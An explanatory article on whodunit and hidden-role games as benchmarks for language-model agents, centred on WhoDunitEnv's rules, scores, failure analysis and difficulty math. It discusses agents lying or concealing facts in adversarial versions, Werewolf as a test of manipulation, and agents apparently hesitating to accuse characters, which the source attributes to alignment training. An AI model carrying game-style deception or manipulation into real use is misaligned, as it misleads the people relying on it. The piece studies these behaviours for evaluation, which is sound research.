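# Whodunit games as tests of how language-model agents reason, question and conceal

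## What these games are and what they ask of a player

In a whodunit game, players who start without all the facts try to work out which of several characters committed some deed. Since at least 2023, researchers have had language-model agents play such games. A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a program prompts turn by turn to choose actions and messages. The agents question one another and share or withhold what they know, and eventually somebody names a culprit. In some versions every player wants the right answer, while in others one of the players is the culprit and wants a wrong answer.

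### A small example

Somebody has stolen a painting, and the eight people who were in the house are the suspects. Each suspect has three attributes, and each attribute has a small set of possible values.

| Suspect | Hat | Glasses | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | red | yes | long |
| Birch | red | yes | short |
| Cole | red | no | long |
| Dunn | red | no | short |
| Eady | green | yes | long |
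| Frost | green | yes | short |
| Grant | green | no | long |
| Hale | green | no | short |

Two agents, A and B, both see this table and are on the same side. The program that runs the game picks a culprit at random and gives each agent facts that the other does not have. A learns that the culprit wears a green hat. B learns that the culprit has no glasses and a short coat.

A first crosses out the four suspects with red hats. That leaves Eady, Frost, Grant and Hale as A's candidate set, the suspects still consistent with everything A knows. A asks whether the culprit wears glasses, and B answers no, which rules out Eady and Frost. A then asks whether the culprit's coat is short, and B answers yes, which leaves only Hale. A makes an accusation, meaning it names Hale as its final answer, and the game ends with a win for both agents.

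We can measure what each step contributed in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Such an answer halves the number of candidates, so identifying the culprit among eight equally likely suspects takes three bits, which narrow the set from eight to four, then two, then one. In general, n equally likely suspects require log₂ n bits, or about 3.3 for ten suspects. A got one bit from the green hat and one from each of B's answers. If A had instead used the first question to ask whether the culprit was Hale, a yes would have identified the culprit, but a no was three times as likely and would have left three suspects.

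B was closer to the solution than A from the start. B's two facts left only Dunn and Hale, so B needed only the colour of the hat to decide between them. If A had opened by volunteering that fact, B could have accused Hale on the next turn. A made no mistake in logic, but sharing the hat's colour first would have been quicker.

In an adversarial version of the game, B secretly plays Hale and wins if A accuses somebody else. B answers truthfully about the glasses, then claims that the coat is long. This leaves only Grant in A's candidate set, so A accuses Grant and B wins. A's deductions were valid, but the conclusion was false because B lied about the coat. Unlike in the cooperative version, an answer rules suspects out only if the speaker is telling the truth, so A has to reason about B as well as the clues.

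B could also have done something milder than lie, such as ignore the question or say it was too dark to be sure about coats. All of these, including the lie, are concealment, meaning any choice of words or silence intended to keep another player from learning a fact.

Many games lie between the two versions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of settings for training and testing agents, allows for cooperative, competitive or mixed rewards. Games with several innocent players and a hidden culprit are usually mixed, because the innocent players share a goal but do not know which of the others share it.

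### Four families of games

The painting theft is an attribute line-up. The best-known game of this kind is Guess Who?, a children's board game from 1979 in which two players each draw a card showing one of 24 faces. Both can see all the faces, but each knows only their own card. They take turns asking yes/no questions about hats, glasses or hair, and the first to identify the other's card wins. The players are rivals, but they have to answer truthfully because the game wouldn't work otherwise. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) has players cooperate instead. In its game, WhoDunitEnv, the agents hold different facts, and play ends when one makes an accusation or the turn limit is reached.

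The card deduction family consists of Clue, called Cluedo outside North America. The solution combines one suspect, one weapon and one room, so there are 324 candidate combinations at the start. Three cards in an envelope show the solution, and the players hold the rest, each seeing only their own hand. *How Clued up are LLMs?* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, 2026) describes the central rule: when a player suggests a combination, an opponent with a matching card must show one, and only the suggester sees it. The rules don't let players lie about their cards but leave some room for concealment, because a player with two matching cards chooses which to show and a suggester may include a card from their own hand. A correct accusation ends the game, while a wrong one eliminates only the accuser.

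Murder mysteries told in prose have no table of attributes, so the player has to work out from the story what matters, such as a motive or an hour that nobody can account for. The simplest version is a reading test, as in *MuSR* (2023), where a model reads a mystery and picks the culprit. In other games, the designers withhold most of the story and the model has to ask questions to uncover it. In *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a model questions five suspects over a fixed number of rounds and then must name the murderer. A second language model plays the suspects, some of whom help the detective while others obstruct it. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the detective decides when to stop, because stating a conclusion ends the game. The culprit may also be a witness or a background character who was not among the original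 suspects.

Prose mysteries also exist as party games. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering Digital Detectives*, built agents for Jubensha, a Chinese genre whose name they translate as "Scripted Murders". Each player reads a private script that tells the story from one character's point of view, and one of the players is the murderer. After several rounds of discussion everybody votes anonymously, and the civilians win if the murderer gets the most votes. The 1,115 games that Wu and colleagues collected average about 129,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), which is far more reading than a line-up requires. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Questioning the Unknown*, describe similar games for four to twelve players that limit the number of questions per round and give each character personal objectives besides finding the killer. Zhong, Xie and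 colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, expect the innocent to cooperate truthfully and the murderer to deceive.

Hidden-role games such as Werewolf drop that restriction. Some players secretly belong to an opposing side, and anyone may say anything. The players are the suspects, there are often several culprits, and most of the evidence is what people say and how they vote. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a nine-player version. Three players are werewolves, who know one another and choose a victim each night. A seer may secretly check one player per night, a witch learns whom the werewolves have attacked and can save that player or poison another, a dying hunter may shoot someone, and three ordinary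 villagers know only their own role. By day the survivors talk and vote someone out. The game ends when no werewolves are left or when they equal the other side in number.

Mafia, the older form of Werewolf, has the same structure, which *CSP4SDG* (2025) describes as an informed minority that acts at night. The video game Among Us adds movement. Crew members carry out tasks around a spaceship while impostors try to kill them, so players gather private information by seeing who was where. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or voting out every impostor, and the impostors win by equalling the crew in number. *Lies We Can See* (2026) lists text-only versions of Among Us, Werewolf and several other hidden-role games for agents to play.

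Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, instead group games by how hidden information becomes public. In "elimination" games it comes out through accusations, votes and killings, in "institution" games through formal procedures such as elections and missions, and in "asymmetry" games through questions, clues and checks for consistency. Their scheme is useful for identifying what kind of evidence an agent learns from, but sorting by who knows what and who may lie is more useful for identifying which abilities a game can test.

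### Four abilities

Every family of games requires deduction, which means working out what follows from the facts at hand, as A did in crossing out the red hats. In a line-up, the facts are explicit and the player reasons by elimination. In a prose mystery, the player must first recognise that a remark about a key or a train time is relevant. In Werewolf, the player draws inferences from other players' conduct, which Zhang and colleagues call social reading.

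Choosing questions is a separate skill. Zhou and colleagues distinguish passive reasoning, in which a model receives all the information it needs and derives the answer, from active reasoning, in which it starts with part of the information and must get the rest by interacting with a source. A model could be excellent at passive reasoning and still waste its turns on questions whose answers it could have predicted. When there are several people to question, it must also choose whom to ask.

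A player with partners, unlike a solitary detective, needs to be able to share facts. A lacked this ability in the cooperative game, where one message about the hat would have replaced two questions. Sharing facts requires some idea of what the partner already knows and what the partner could do with one more fact.

Concealing, like sharing, requires a player to work out what the others know, but the aim is to keep them from learning something. In the painting game, a good concealer would see that the glasses were safe to admit, since a truthful answer left A with two candidates, and that the coat was the thing to lie about. Zhang and colleagues use a broader category, social influence, which means shaping other players' beliefs and decisions through communication. It includes honest persuasion as well as deceit, so a high score for influence would not by itself show that an agent conceals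 well.

Innocent players, like culprits, may have to conceal some of what they know, even while sharing information to help their side. A seer in Werewolf who has found a werewolf can help the village by announcing it, but doing so also tells the remaining werewolves whom to kill next. In Avalon, a hidden-role game about quests, the role of Merlin is built around this problem. Under the rules described in *CSP4SDG*, Merlin is a good character who knows who the evil players are, and the evil side can still win at the end by identifying Merlin. Merlin therefore has to steer the good players without appearing to know too much.

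### Why researchers use games for this

The main attraction of these games as tests is that the truth is known. The program that deals out the roles or picks the culprit keeps a record, so an accusation can be scored by comparing it with that record. The score is meaningful only if the agents have no access to the record. Gao and colleagues enforce this in code instead of relying on instructions to the agent. Only the game engine stores the true roles, and each agent receives a text containing what its role may see. The researchers consult the truth after the game. Outside games, it is usually much harder to establish what an agent knew when it made a misleading statement.

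Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced a public arena where models play one another, compares games with two older kinds of test. A model may have seen the answers to a fixed set of questions in its training data, and tests that rely on human judges reflect the judges' preferences. Games partly avoid both problems, and those with opponents get harder as the opponents improve. A cooperative line-up has no opponent, so the designer has to make it harder by adding suspects or attributes. But a program can generate unlimited new line-ups, whereas a murder mystery script takes a lot of work to write and, as Zhu and colleagues note, can be played only once.

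A puzzle that gives the solver all the facts at once would share most of these advantages, but it would test only a short stretch of deduction, because the solver would have nothing to ask and nobody to inform or mislead. Ansell and Toney-Wails add that isolated problems do not show whether a model can stay consistent over dozens of interdependent inferences as new evidence keeps arriving. A game can test this because it runs over many turns.

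Games also let researchers watch an agent deceive without harming anyone. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, gives this as a reason for Google DeepMind adding Werewolf to the arena. A model plays both villager and werewolf, so the game tests how well it detects manipulation and how well it manipulates.

However, the automatic score only measures whether the accusation was right, not whether the questions were sensible or the cover story was good. The agents' introductions and discussions have no single correct answer to compare with, so Zhong and colleagues have a strong language model grade them. Winning or losing is also only a rough guide to any one player's skill. Gao and colleagues point out that a player can decide well and still lose because a teammate blunders later, or decide poorly and win because an opponent blunders.

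## How an attribute-based whodunit environment works

WhoDunitEnv is a cooperative line-up game that Barbi and colleagues published in February 2025. A program creates the line-up by giving each suspect a random value for every attribute, with no two suspects alike, and then picks one suspect at random as the culprit. The agents all play detectives, and the suspects, including the culprit, are only rows in a table. The agents take turns in a fixed order.

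These are some of the attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Hat | brown, black | both versions |
| Mood | happy, sad | both versions |
| Eye colour | blue, brown, green | both versions |
| Glasses | circular, square | both versions |
| Hobby | basketball, dancing | both versions |
| Height | short, tall | symmetric version only |
| Occupation | professional, student | symmetric version only |

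Eye colour has three values and every other attribute has two. The symmetric version uses 20 attributes, and the asymmetric version probably uses 12. Barbi and colleagues give the second number as 11 in their main text but 12 in their appendix, and there are 12 attributes both in their full list and in the instructions for the one game they print at length.

### The asymmetric version

Two agents, called Accuser and Intel, play this version. Accuser has a complete description of the culprit but knows nothing about the line-up except that it has ten suspects, numbered 1 to 10. Intel has a complete description of every suspect but doesn't know which one is the culprit.

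On its turn, Accuser can ask whether a particular suspect has a particular value, for example whether suspect 4 wears a brown hat. It can also ask for general information without naming a suspect or an attribute, or accuse somebody, which ends the game. Intel can answer a specific question with yes or no, or it can send what Barbi and colleagues call a broad message, in which it chooses one value, such as a black hat, and lists every suspect who has it. Intel may send a broad message even when Accuser asked a yes/no question, which can help because the list gives Accuser information about all ten suspects instead of one.

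Each game is limited to 31 turns. Accuser goes first, so it gets 16 turns and Intel gets 15, which allows 15 questions with answers and then an accusation. Accuser could learn everything it needs about the line-up from only 13 well-chosen broad messages (two for eye colour and one for each of the other 11 attributes), so a pair that made no mistakes could win every game.

The agents communicate through stock sentences instead of chatting freely. On each turn the program sends an agent its instructions, its private information, the record of all messages so far and the turn number. The agent replies by filling in a short form. The first field is for its thoughts, which the other agent does not see. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it acts is a common technique called ReAct. The other fields give the number of the chosen action and, where the action needs them, a suspect, an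 attribute and a value. The program turns these fields into a stock sentence, such as one reporting that Intel has answered that suspect 3 wears a brown hat, and adds it to the record that both agents see.

### A game that went wrong

Barbi and colleagues print one asymmetric game up to its 25th turn, with an Accuser called Beth and an Intel called Alex. According to the revised paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop for Research on Agent Language Models* (2025), the culprit was suspect 3. Beth knew twelve facts, including that the culprit had blue eyes, circular glasses, long hair, a brown hat and a sad mood, and played basketball. The table shows how Beth should have narrowed down the suspects over the first ten turns.

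| After turn | What Beth had learned | Candidate set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Suspect 1 does not have circular glasses | 2 to 10 |
| 4 | Only 1, 3, 5, 8 and 9 play basketball | 3, 5, 8, 9 |
| 8 | Everybody except 3 and 8 has brown eyes | 3, 8 |
| 10 | Suspects 1, 5, 8 and 10 have black hats | 3 |

Beth could therefore have accused suspect 3 on turn 11 and won. Instead it used its next seven turns to ask more questions about suspect 3, apparently to check the description one attribute at a time. It asked about the hat three times and the hair twice, because Alex kept sending lists about other attributes. Then it asked whether suspect 3 was in a sad mood, and Alex said it was not.

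That answer was false, and it conflicted with the list of happy suspects Alex had sent four turns earlier, which did not include suspect 3. Since there are only two moods, suspect 3 had to be sad. Beth may not have been able to infer this, because Accuser's instructions name the attributes but not their values. But Beth had other grounds for suspicion, because Alex had listed only suspects 3 and 8 as having blue eyes, and suspect 8 had a black hat. If suspect 3 was not the culprit, nobody was, so at least one of Alex's messages had to be wrong. On turn 25 Beth dropped suspect 3 and asked for more general information, hoping to find another suspect with blue eyes, circular glasses, long hair, a brown hat and a sad mood.

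Barbi and colleagues present this as an example of hallucination, in which a language model states something false as though it were fact. That fairly describes what Alex did, but I think Beth's mistake matters at least as much. If Beth had noticed on turn 11 that the case was solved, it would never have received the false answer.

### The symmetric version

In this version, every agent sees all 20 suspects and their 20 attributes each, but starts with only three facts about the culprit. Different agents hold different facts. The game lasts at most 20 turns, and on its turn an agent can share one of its facts with the whole group, accuse a suspect, or skip. Barbi and colleagues do not give the number of agents, and their instructions leave it blank.

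Agents can't ask questions here, so each has to judge which of its facts the others most need. If 12 of the remaining suspects have short hair and only three have green eyes, an agent that knows both facts about the culprit should share the eye color first. Each agent also has to judge when the group knows enough, because any agent can end the game for everybody. The "rogue agents" in the paper's title are agents whose mistakes make the whole group fail, not agents that act with malice.

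The two versions also differ in how errors can enter the record. In the symmetric version, an agent shares a fact by giving only its number, and the program prints the fact, so no agent can misstate it. A wrong accusation must then come from the accuser's reasoning, either because it crossed out the wrong suspects or because it accused while several were left. In the asymmetric version, Intel writes its own answers and lists and can get them wrong, as Alex showed.

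### Success rate and precision

Barbi and colleagues tested three models on 180 games of each version. Two of them, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The third was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each open-weight model played the full set of games four times, and GPT-4o played it three times because of the cost.

Their main measure is the success rate, the share of games that end in a correct accusation. They also report precision, the share of accusations that are correct, which excludes games without an accusation. Dividing the success rate by the precision gives the share of games that ended in an accusation. For Qwen in the asymmetric version, this is 60% divided by 78%, or about 77%, so the other 23% of games ran out of turns. The table gives averages over the repeated runs, and its columns for wrong and missing accusations come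 from this calculation.

| Version | Model | Right accusation (success rate) | Wrong accusation | No accusation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Qwen-2.5-72B | 60% | 17% | 23% | 78% |
| Asymmetric | Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 18% | 28% | 75% |
| Asymmetric | GPT-4o | 62% | 38% | under 1% | 62% |
| Symmetric | Qwen-2.5-72B | 62% | 38% | 1% | 62% |
| Symmetric | Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 37% | 7% | 61% |
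| Symmetric | GPT-4o | 67% | 33% | 0% | 67% |

A random guess would be right 10% of the time in the asymmetric version and 5% in the symmetric one. All three models did far better than that, but in the asymmetric version they all fell far short of the 100% that perfect play would achieve.

In the asymmetric version, GPT-4o had the highest success rate and the lowest precision. It almost always accused somebody, and it was wrong more than a third of the time. The open models named the wrong suspect about half as often, but they ran out of turns without accusing anyone in roughly a quarter of their games. Which behavior is better depends on how harmful a false accusation is. The success rate counts a false accusation the same as no accusation, so an agent trying to maximize only this measure should always name somebody on its last turn. If Qwen had narrowed the line-up to two suspects in each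 of its unfinished games and then picked one at random, it would have won about half of those games. Its success rate would have risen from 60% to about 71%, well ahead of GPT-4o's, without any improvement in its deductions.

However, the instructions discourage guessing. Accuser is to name a suspect if only one fits, and otherwise to ask for more information. An agent that followed these instructions exactly would run out of turns before it would guess. This may explain some of the open models' unfinished games, though repeated questions like Beth's must explain some too. The symmetric version's instructions also include a warning that a wrong choice will lose points, but neither of the two measures deducts any.

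Precision here depends on the rules as well as on the model, so Qwen's results in the asymmetric games don't show that it is cautious in general. In the symmetric version, it accused somebody in 99% of games, and its precision fell to 62%. One likely reason is that several agents can accuse in that version, and the game ends as soon as one does. Another is that agents have no questions to repeat.

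Small differences between models do not mean much either. The revised paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop for Research on Agent Language Models* reports a temperature of 0, a setting that should remove nearly all randomness from a model's choice of words. Even so, Llama's success rate on the same 180 asymmetric games ranged from 51% to 57% over four runs. GPT-4o's two-point lead over Qwen is much smaller than that six-point spread.

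All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The percentages still show how a score breaks down, but they are a poor guide to how often current agents would win.

### What went wrong in the games

Barbi and colleagues built the environment to test a monitor that estimates a game's chance of success from how uncertain an agent is when it writes a suspect's number. If the estimate is too low, the monitor restarts the game. In the asymmetric version, allowing the monitor one restart raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points for GPT-4o and by more than 10 for each open model, while restarting at random moments raised Qwen's success rate by less than 3.

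They then read 50 cases in which the monitor had raised an alarm, all from asymmetric games played by Llama. In 48% of them, an agent had shared false information. In another 16%, an agent kept asking about the same suspect after it had received the relevant facts. One Accuser looking for somebody with green eyes learned that suspect 6 had brown eyes, noted in its thoughts that they were not green, and then asked again whether they were green.

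In 8% of cases, an agent lost track of its role. In 4%, Accuser forgot something that Intel had told it. One Accuser wrote that it did not know the length of suspect 6's hair, although Intel had listed suspect 6 among those with long hair. Barbi and colleagues found no concrete problem in the remaining 24%, which may have been false alarms.

Most of these errors are closer to clerical mistakes than to failures of deduction. Intel mainly reads values off a table, and much of Accuser's job is to remember what the table contains. A model that failed at either task would get a low score even if it could reason well from facts in front of it. So a low success rate in the asymmetric version is weak evidence that a model is bad at deduction.

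The exact percentages may be unreliable because they come from only fifty cases, all selected by the monitor. The monitor reacts to uncertainty, so it will tend to miss games in which an agent is confidently wrong, and about a fifth of games failed without any alarm. GPT-4o's failures were nearly all wrong accusations, so it might have produced quite a different list. Each case also gets only one label, although Beth and Alex's game contained false information, repeated questions and a missed deduction.

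### "Accuse" and "award"

The agents in these experiments were not actually told that they were solving a crime. Barbi and colleagues had noticed that agents often struggled with the task when the instructions contained the words "accuse", "suspect" and "culprit". They replaced these with "award", "character" and "winner", so that the agents were looking for the person who should receive a prize. The rules stayed the same, and every result above comes from the reworded game. (The rewording was not quite complete, since the instructions for the symmetric version still have a line about what to write "if accusing".)

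Barbi and colleagues suggest that the cause may be alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. A model that has learned not to make damaging claims about people might hesitate to call somebody a culprit, even in a game. This explanation is plausible, but they do not report how much worse the agents did with the original words.

If the effect is real, it matters for every whodunit score, because two games with identical logic can give different results. A model that scores lower than another at a murder mystery may be worse at reasoning, or it may only be more reluctant to accuse anybody. Reporting success rate and precision separately helps a little, because reluctance should lead to games without an accusation, and bad reasoning more often to wrong accusations. But an agent that is careful or keeps repeating its questions also runs out of turns, so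 a game without an accusation is not proof of reluctance.

The new wording may also have made the agents more willing to guess, because giving a prize to the wrong person does less harm than accusing an innocent one. This might partly explain GPT-4o's many wrong accusations, but results for only one wording can't show whether it does.

The obvious check is to play the same games in both wordings, with the same line-ups and culprits, and publish both scores. This is easy for a line-up game because only a few words change, and Barbi and colleagues put the cost of 180 games with GPT-4o at about $30. Rewording is much harder for a prose mystery, where the crime is most of the text, or for Werewolf, where accusing people is most of the play. Scores in those games may include an unmeasured reaction to the theme, and its size could well differ between models.

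### Nobody has a reason to lie

The goal of every agent in WhoDunitEnv is to find the right answer, so the environment does not measure deception, and its scores are not evidence about whether a model is honest.

The asymmetric games nevertheless contain many false statements. For example, Alex told Beth that suspect 3 was not sad, though Alex had nothing to gain by misleading her. If Alex had been playing the culprit, the same statement would have looked like a well-timed lie. Anyone who counts false statements as lies in an adversarial game needs to know how often the same model makes them when it is trying to help, and a cooperative game like this one is a good way to measure that.

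## How the attributes set the difficulty

WhoDunitEnv's line-ups have ten suspects in the asymmetric version and twenty in the symmetric one. Simple probability shows how hard such line-ups are before any model plays them.

### How many facts it takes

Suppose there are N suspects, every attribute has two values, and the program chooses each value by tossing a fair coin. A fact about the culprit, such as a brown hat, then fits any one innocent suspect with probability 1/2, and m different facts all fit that suspect with probability 1/2^m. There are N − 1 innocent suspects, so the average number who still match after m facts is:

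(N − 1) / 2^m

The facts single out the culprit only if every innocent suspect fails to match at least one of them. Each does so with probability 1 − 1/2^m, independently of the others, so the probability that only the culprit is left is:

(1 − 1/2^m)^(N − 1)

For ten suspects and three facts, this is (7/8)^9, or about 30%.

| Facts known | Innocents left, 10 suspects | Culprit singled out, 10 suspects | Innocents left, 20 suspects | Culprit singled out, 20 suspects |
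|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 30% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 56% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 6 | 0.14 | 87% | 0.30 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 97% | 0.07 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Four facts often fail to identify one suspect out of ten, even though this takes only 3.3 bits of information. That figure is a minimum, which a player reaches only if the facts keep dividing the remaining candidates evenly. In the painting theft, each combination of hat, glasses and coat belonged to exactly one suspect, so three facts were always enough. In a random line-up, some combinations belong to several suspects and others to none.

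Doubling the number of suspects requires only about one more fact. Identifying the culprit in at least 95% of games takes eight facts with ten suspects, nine with twenty and eleven with a hundred.

A player can also guess at random among its remaining candidates, and is right with probability (1 − (1 − 1/2^m)^N) / (N/2^m), which is 37% for twenty suspects and three facts. So in the symmetric version of WhoDunitEnv, an agent could ignore every message, guess among the suspects who fit its own three facts, and win more than a third of its games. This is a better baseline than the 5% for a blind guess, and it makes the 56% to 67% success rates that Barbi and colleagues report for that version look less impressive.

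### Attributes that are not fair coins

An attribute with three equally common values is more useful than one with two, because an innocent suspect matches the culprit on it only a third of the time instead of half. Attributes are less useful on average when some values are more common than others. The chance of a match is the sum of the squares of each value's share of suspects. If 80% of people have no hat and 20% have one, the chance is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Three such facts leave an average of 2.8 innocents out of nine and single out the culprit in 19% of games, compared with 30% when each attribute has two equally common values.

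Difficulty varies widely around the average, since a culprit with rare features is easy to find. In the game between Beth and Alex, two suspects had blue eyes and eight had brown, while two had white shoes and eight had red. The culprit had blue eyes and red shoes. Alex's list of blue-eyed suspects was therefore enough to cut the field from ten to two, whereas the list of suspects with red shoes would by itself have cut it only to eight. Splits like these are common in small line-ups even when the program picks each suspect's attributes at random with equal odds. With ten suspects, only a quarter of two-valued attributes split five and five, and about one in nine splits eight and two or more unevenly.

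Attributes can also be linked. Suppose that 90% of suspects have shoes that match their hat. Then 82% of the innocents who share the culprit's hat will also share the culprit's shoes, so learning about the shoes rules out far fewer than half of them. Realistic characters tend to have such links. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used a version of Guess Who? whose characters each have 17 attributes, including gender and facial hair. A player who knows that the character is a woman learns little from hearing that she has no mustache.

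### Do more attributes make suspects harder to tell apart?

Barbi and colleagues list the number of attributes as one way to adjust the difficulty of WhoDunitEnv, writing that more attributes create "more specific suspects that are harder to set apart". With random values, more attributes do make suspects more specific, but also easier to set apart. Two suspects with 12 two-valued attributes differ in six of them on average, and two suspects with 20 differ in ten. In a ten-suspect line-up with 12 attributes, there is a 16% chance that at least one innocent suspect differs from the culprit in two attributes or fewer. With 20 attributes, the chance is 0.2%. Extra attributes also don't increase the number of facts a player needs, since neither formula includes the number of attributes.

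The claim would be true if the designer deliberately placed near-twins in the line-up. Suppose one innocent suspect is a copy of the culprit with a single attribute changed. Facts can rule out this twin only if they include the changed attribute. Six facts chosen at random from 12 attributes include it half the time, so the chance of singling out the culprit among ten suspects falls from 87% to 44%. With 20 attributes it falls to 26%, because six facts are less likely to include the changed attribute. WhoDunitEnv's program doesn't add near-twins. It only prevents identical suspects, which with its 12 attributes would appear in fewer than one in a hundred ten-suspect line-ups anyway.

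Barbi and colleagues gave the symmetric version more attributes because they considered it the easier of the two. They may have reasoned that each added attribute makes the game harder by giving the agents more to read. An agent like Beth, who checks a description one attribute at a time, would also need more turns to check a longer one. But Barbi and colleagues did not run the same game with different numbers of attributes, so how much the number affects difficulty is unknown.

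### Logical difficulty and reading load

Logical difficulty and reading load both make a game harder. Logical difficulty depends on how many facts the player needs and how hard they are to combine, and even a perfect reader would face it. Reading load is the amount of text the player has to track. A line-up with 10 suspects and 12 attributes has 120 entries, and one with 20 of each has 400. Going from ten suspects to a thousand means the player needs fewer than seven additional facts, but it makes the table a hundred times as long. Adding suspects therefore soon makes the game mainly a reading test.

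A designer can vary the reading load or the logical difficulty while holding the other fixed. To raise only the reading load, the designer can keep the suspects, the culprit and the facts, and add attributes that no fact mentions. Every message then leaves the same candidate set as before. If the agents can ask questions, the new attributes should be off limits, or some agents will waste turns on them. To raise only the logical difficulty, the designer can keep the table the same size but change its values so that more suspects resemble the culprit, or give out facts that rule out the same suspects.

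Experiments on other puzzles suggest that reading load matters a good deal. In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) added red herrings to zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and each person's job, hobby or pet. One red herring was that the person who plays handball knows that snails are molluscs. In puzzles about Danish open sandwiches instead of houses, with four objects and five attributes, five red herrings lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 15 ± 7 points. Red herrings made little difference on small puzzles.

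Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in 474 games in which a model questions a program to discover something hidden. They inserted irrelevant sentences into the rules and meaningless fragments into the answers, leaving the evidence unchanged. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 49% to 43%, and Gemini-3.1-pro's from 74% to 70%. Retelling the same games as stories about healthcare, law or transport also lowered Gemini-3.1-pro's success rate by 3 to 7 points, depending on the difficulty level, although GPT-5.4's rose slightly at the easiest level.

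Extra text can lower a model's accuracy even when it doesn't confuse the model. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% less reasoning than on the same problems alone, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 68%. In the reasoning inspected from a related model, the model noticed that the passages were irrelevant, but then checked its answer less. With two other models, most of the loss came on medium and hard problems. The effect of reading load therefore depends on logical difficulty, so a test of one should include several levels of the other.

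A model can also find the right facts and still answer wrongly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, could still retrieve all the evidence for 970 of 1,000 questions after padding had stretched them to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy dropped by 24%. A line-up is much shorter, but Rodionov and colleagues saw reasoning shrink by 18% after only a few hundred extra tokens.

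### Suspects, turns, questions and the division of facts

The number of suspects is the only one of these settings that Barbi and colleagues varied by itself. Llama-3.1-70B played the asymmetric version with 6, 10 and 14 suspects, and its success rate fell as the number of suspects rose. (They call this the symmetric version in the chart's caption but the asymmetric one in the text.) The monitor that restarts doubtful games helped at every size, although they had trained it only on games with ten suspects. One restart added 14.0 points with six suspects, 10.7 with ten and 11.7 with fourteen.

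Success may have fallen because Accuser has only 15 questions, rather than because the deductions became too hard. The table shows how many questions Accuser would need on average if Intel always replied with a list about a new attribute, and how many if Accuser asked only about one suspect at a time. It assumes that each attribute has two values, and the last column assumes 12 attributes.

| Suspects | Lists needed to single out the culprit | Single-suspect questions needed to rule out every innocent | Entries in Intel's table |
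|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8 | 10 | 72 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 18 | 120 |
| 14 | 5.1 | 26 | 168 |

A pair that uses lists has plenty of time even with fourteen suspects. An agent that asks about one suspect at a time needs about two questions to rule out each innocent, so it starts to run out of time somewhere between six and ten suspects. Intel also has more entries to misread in a larger table, and a blind guess is right 7% of the time with fourteen suspects, compared with 17% with six. A curve of success against the number of suspects mixes all these effects.

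A shorter turn limit would make the game harder without adding any text. With 11 turns, Accuser could ask only five questions, and five lists about randomly chosen attributes single out one of ten suspects in 75% of games. The pair would then have to choose its lists well or guess. But a tight limit may also lead agents to accuse early if they can see how few turns are left.

Grand and colleagues used the question budget in this way when they adapted an existing one-player Guess Who? for language models. The original had 24 characters and allowed 40 questions, so a model could ask about every name in turn. They had GPT-5 write 76 more characters, checked that all 100 could be told apart, and cut the budget to eight questions followed by a single guess. A model that asks about names would now win only 9% of its games on average.

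Finding one character in a hundred takes about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), so seven questions that each halve the candidates are enough, leaving one of the eight to spare. Uneven splits yield less than one bit per question. Eight questions that each split the candidates 70–30 would yield about 7.1 bits on average, which is just enough, while eight 80–20 splits would yield only 5.8. WhoDunitEnv allows 15 questions for 3.3 bits, which is generous provided that the agents use the lists.

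How the designer divides the facts can matter as much as how many there are. One agent that holds all six facts has nothing to ask, while two agents that hold three each face the same logic but have to communicate. The total number of facts also limits the score. Two agents with three different facts each can identify the culprit among twenty suspects in only 74% of games, even if they share everything, and have to guess in the rest. With three agents and nine facts, the figure is 96%. Anyone who reports a score for the symmetric version should therefore say how many agents played and whether their combined facts always identify the culprit.

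### What logic puzzles do differently

Designers of logic puzzles usually guarantee a unique answer. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) generated 1,000 zebra puzzles by starting from a random solution and listing clues that are true of it. A program then removed clues as long as a solver confirmed that only one solution fit the rest. The designer of a whodunit could use the same check and redeal the facts if they leave more than one suspect.

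Their main measure of difficulty is the size of the search space. In a puzzle with N houses and M attributes, each attribute has N values, and each value belongs to exactly one house. There are N! ways to assign the values of one attribute, so there are (N!)^M possible solutions. Five houses with four attributes have about 207 million possible solutions, and adding a fifth attribute multiplies this by 120, to about 25 billion.

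More attributes make a zebra puzzle harder because the solver has to reconstruct the whole table. In a line-up, someone already has the table, and the unknown is which of its N rows describes the culprit, so there are N possible answers however many attributes the table includes.

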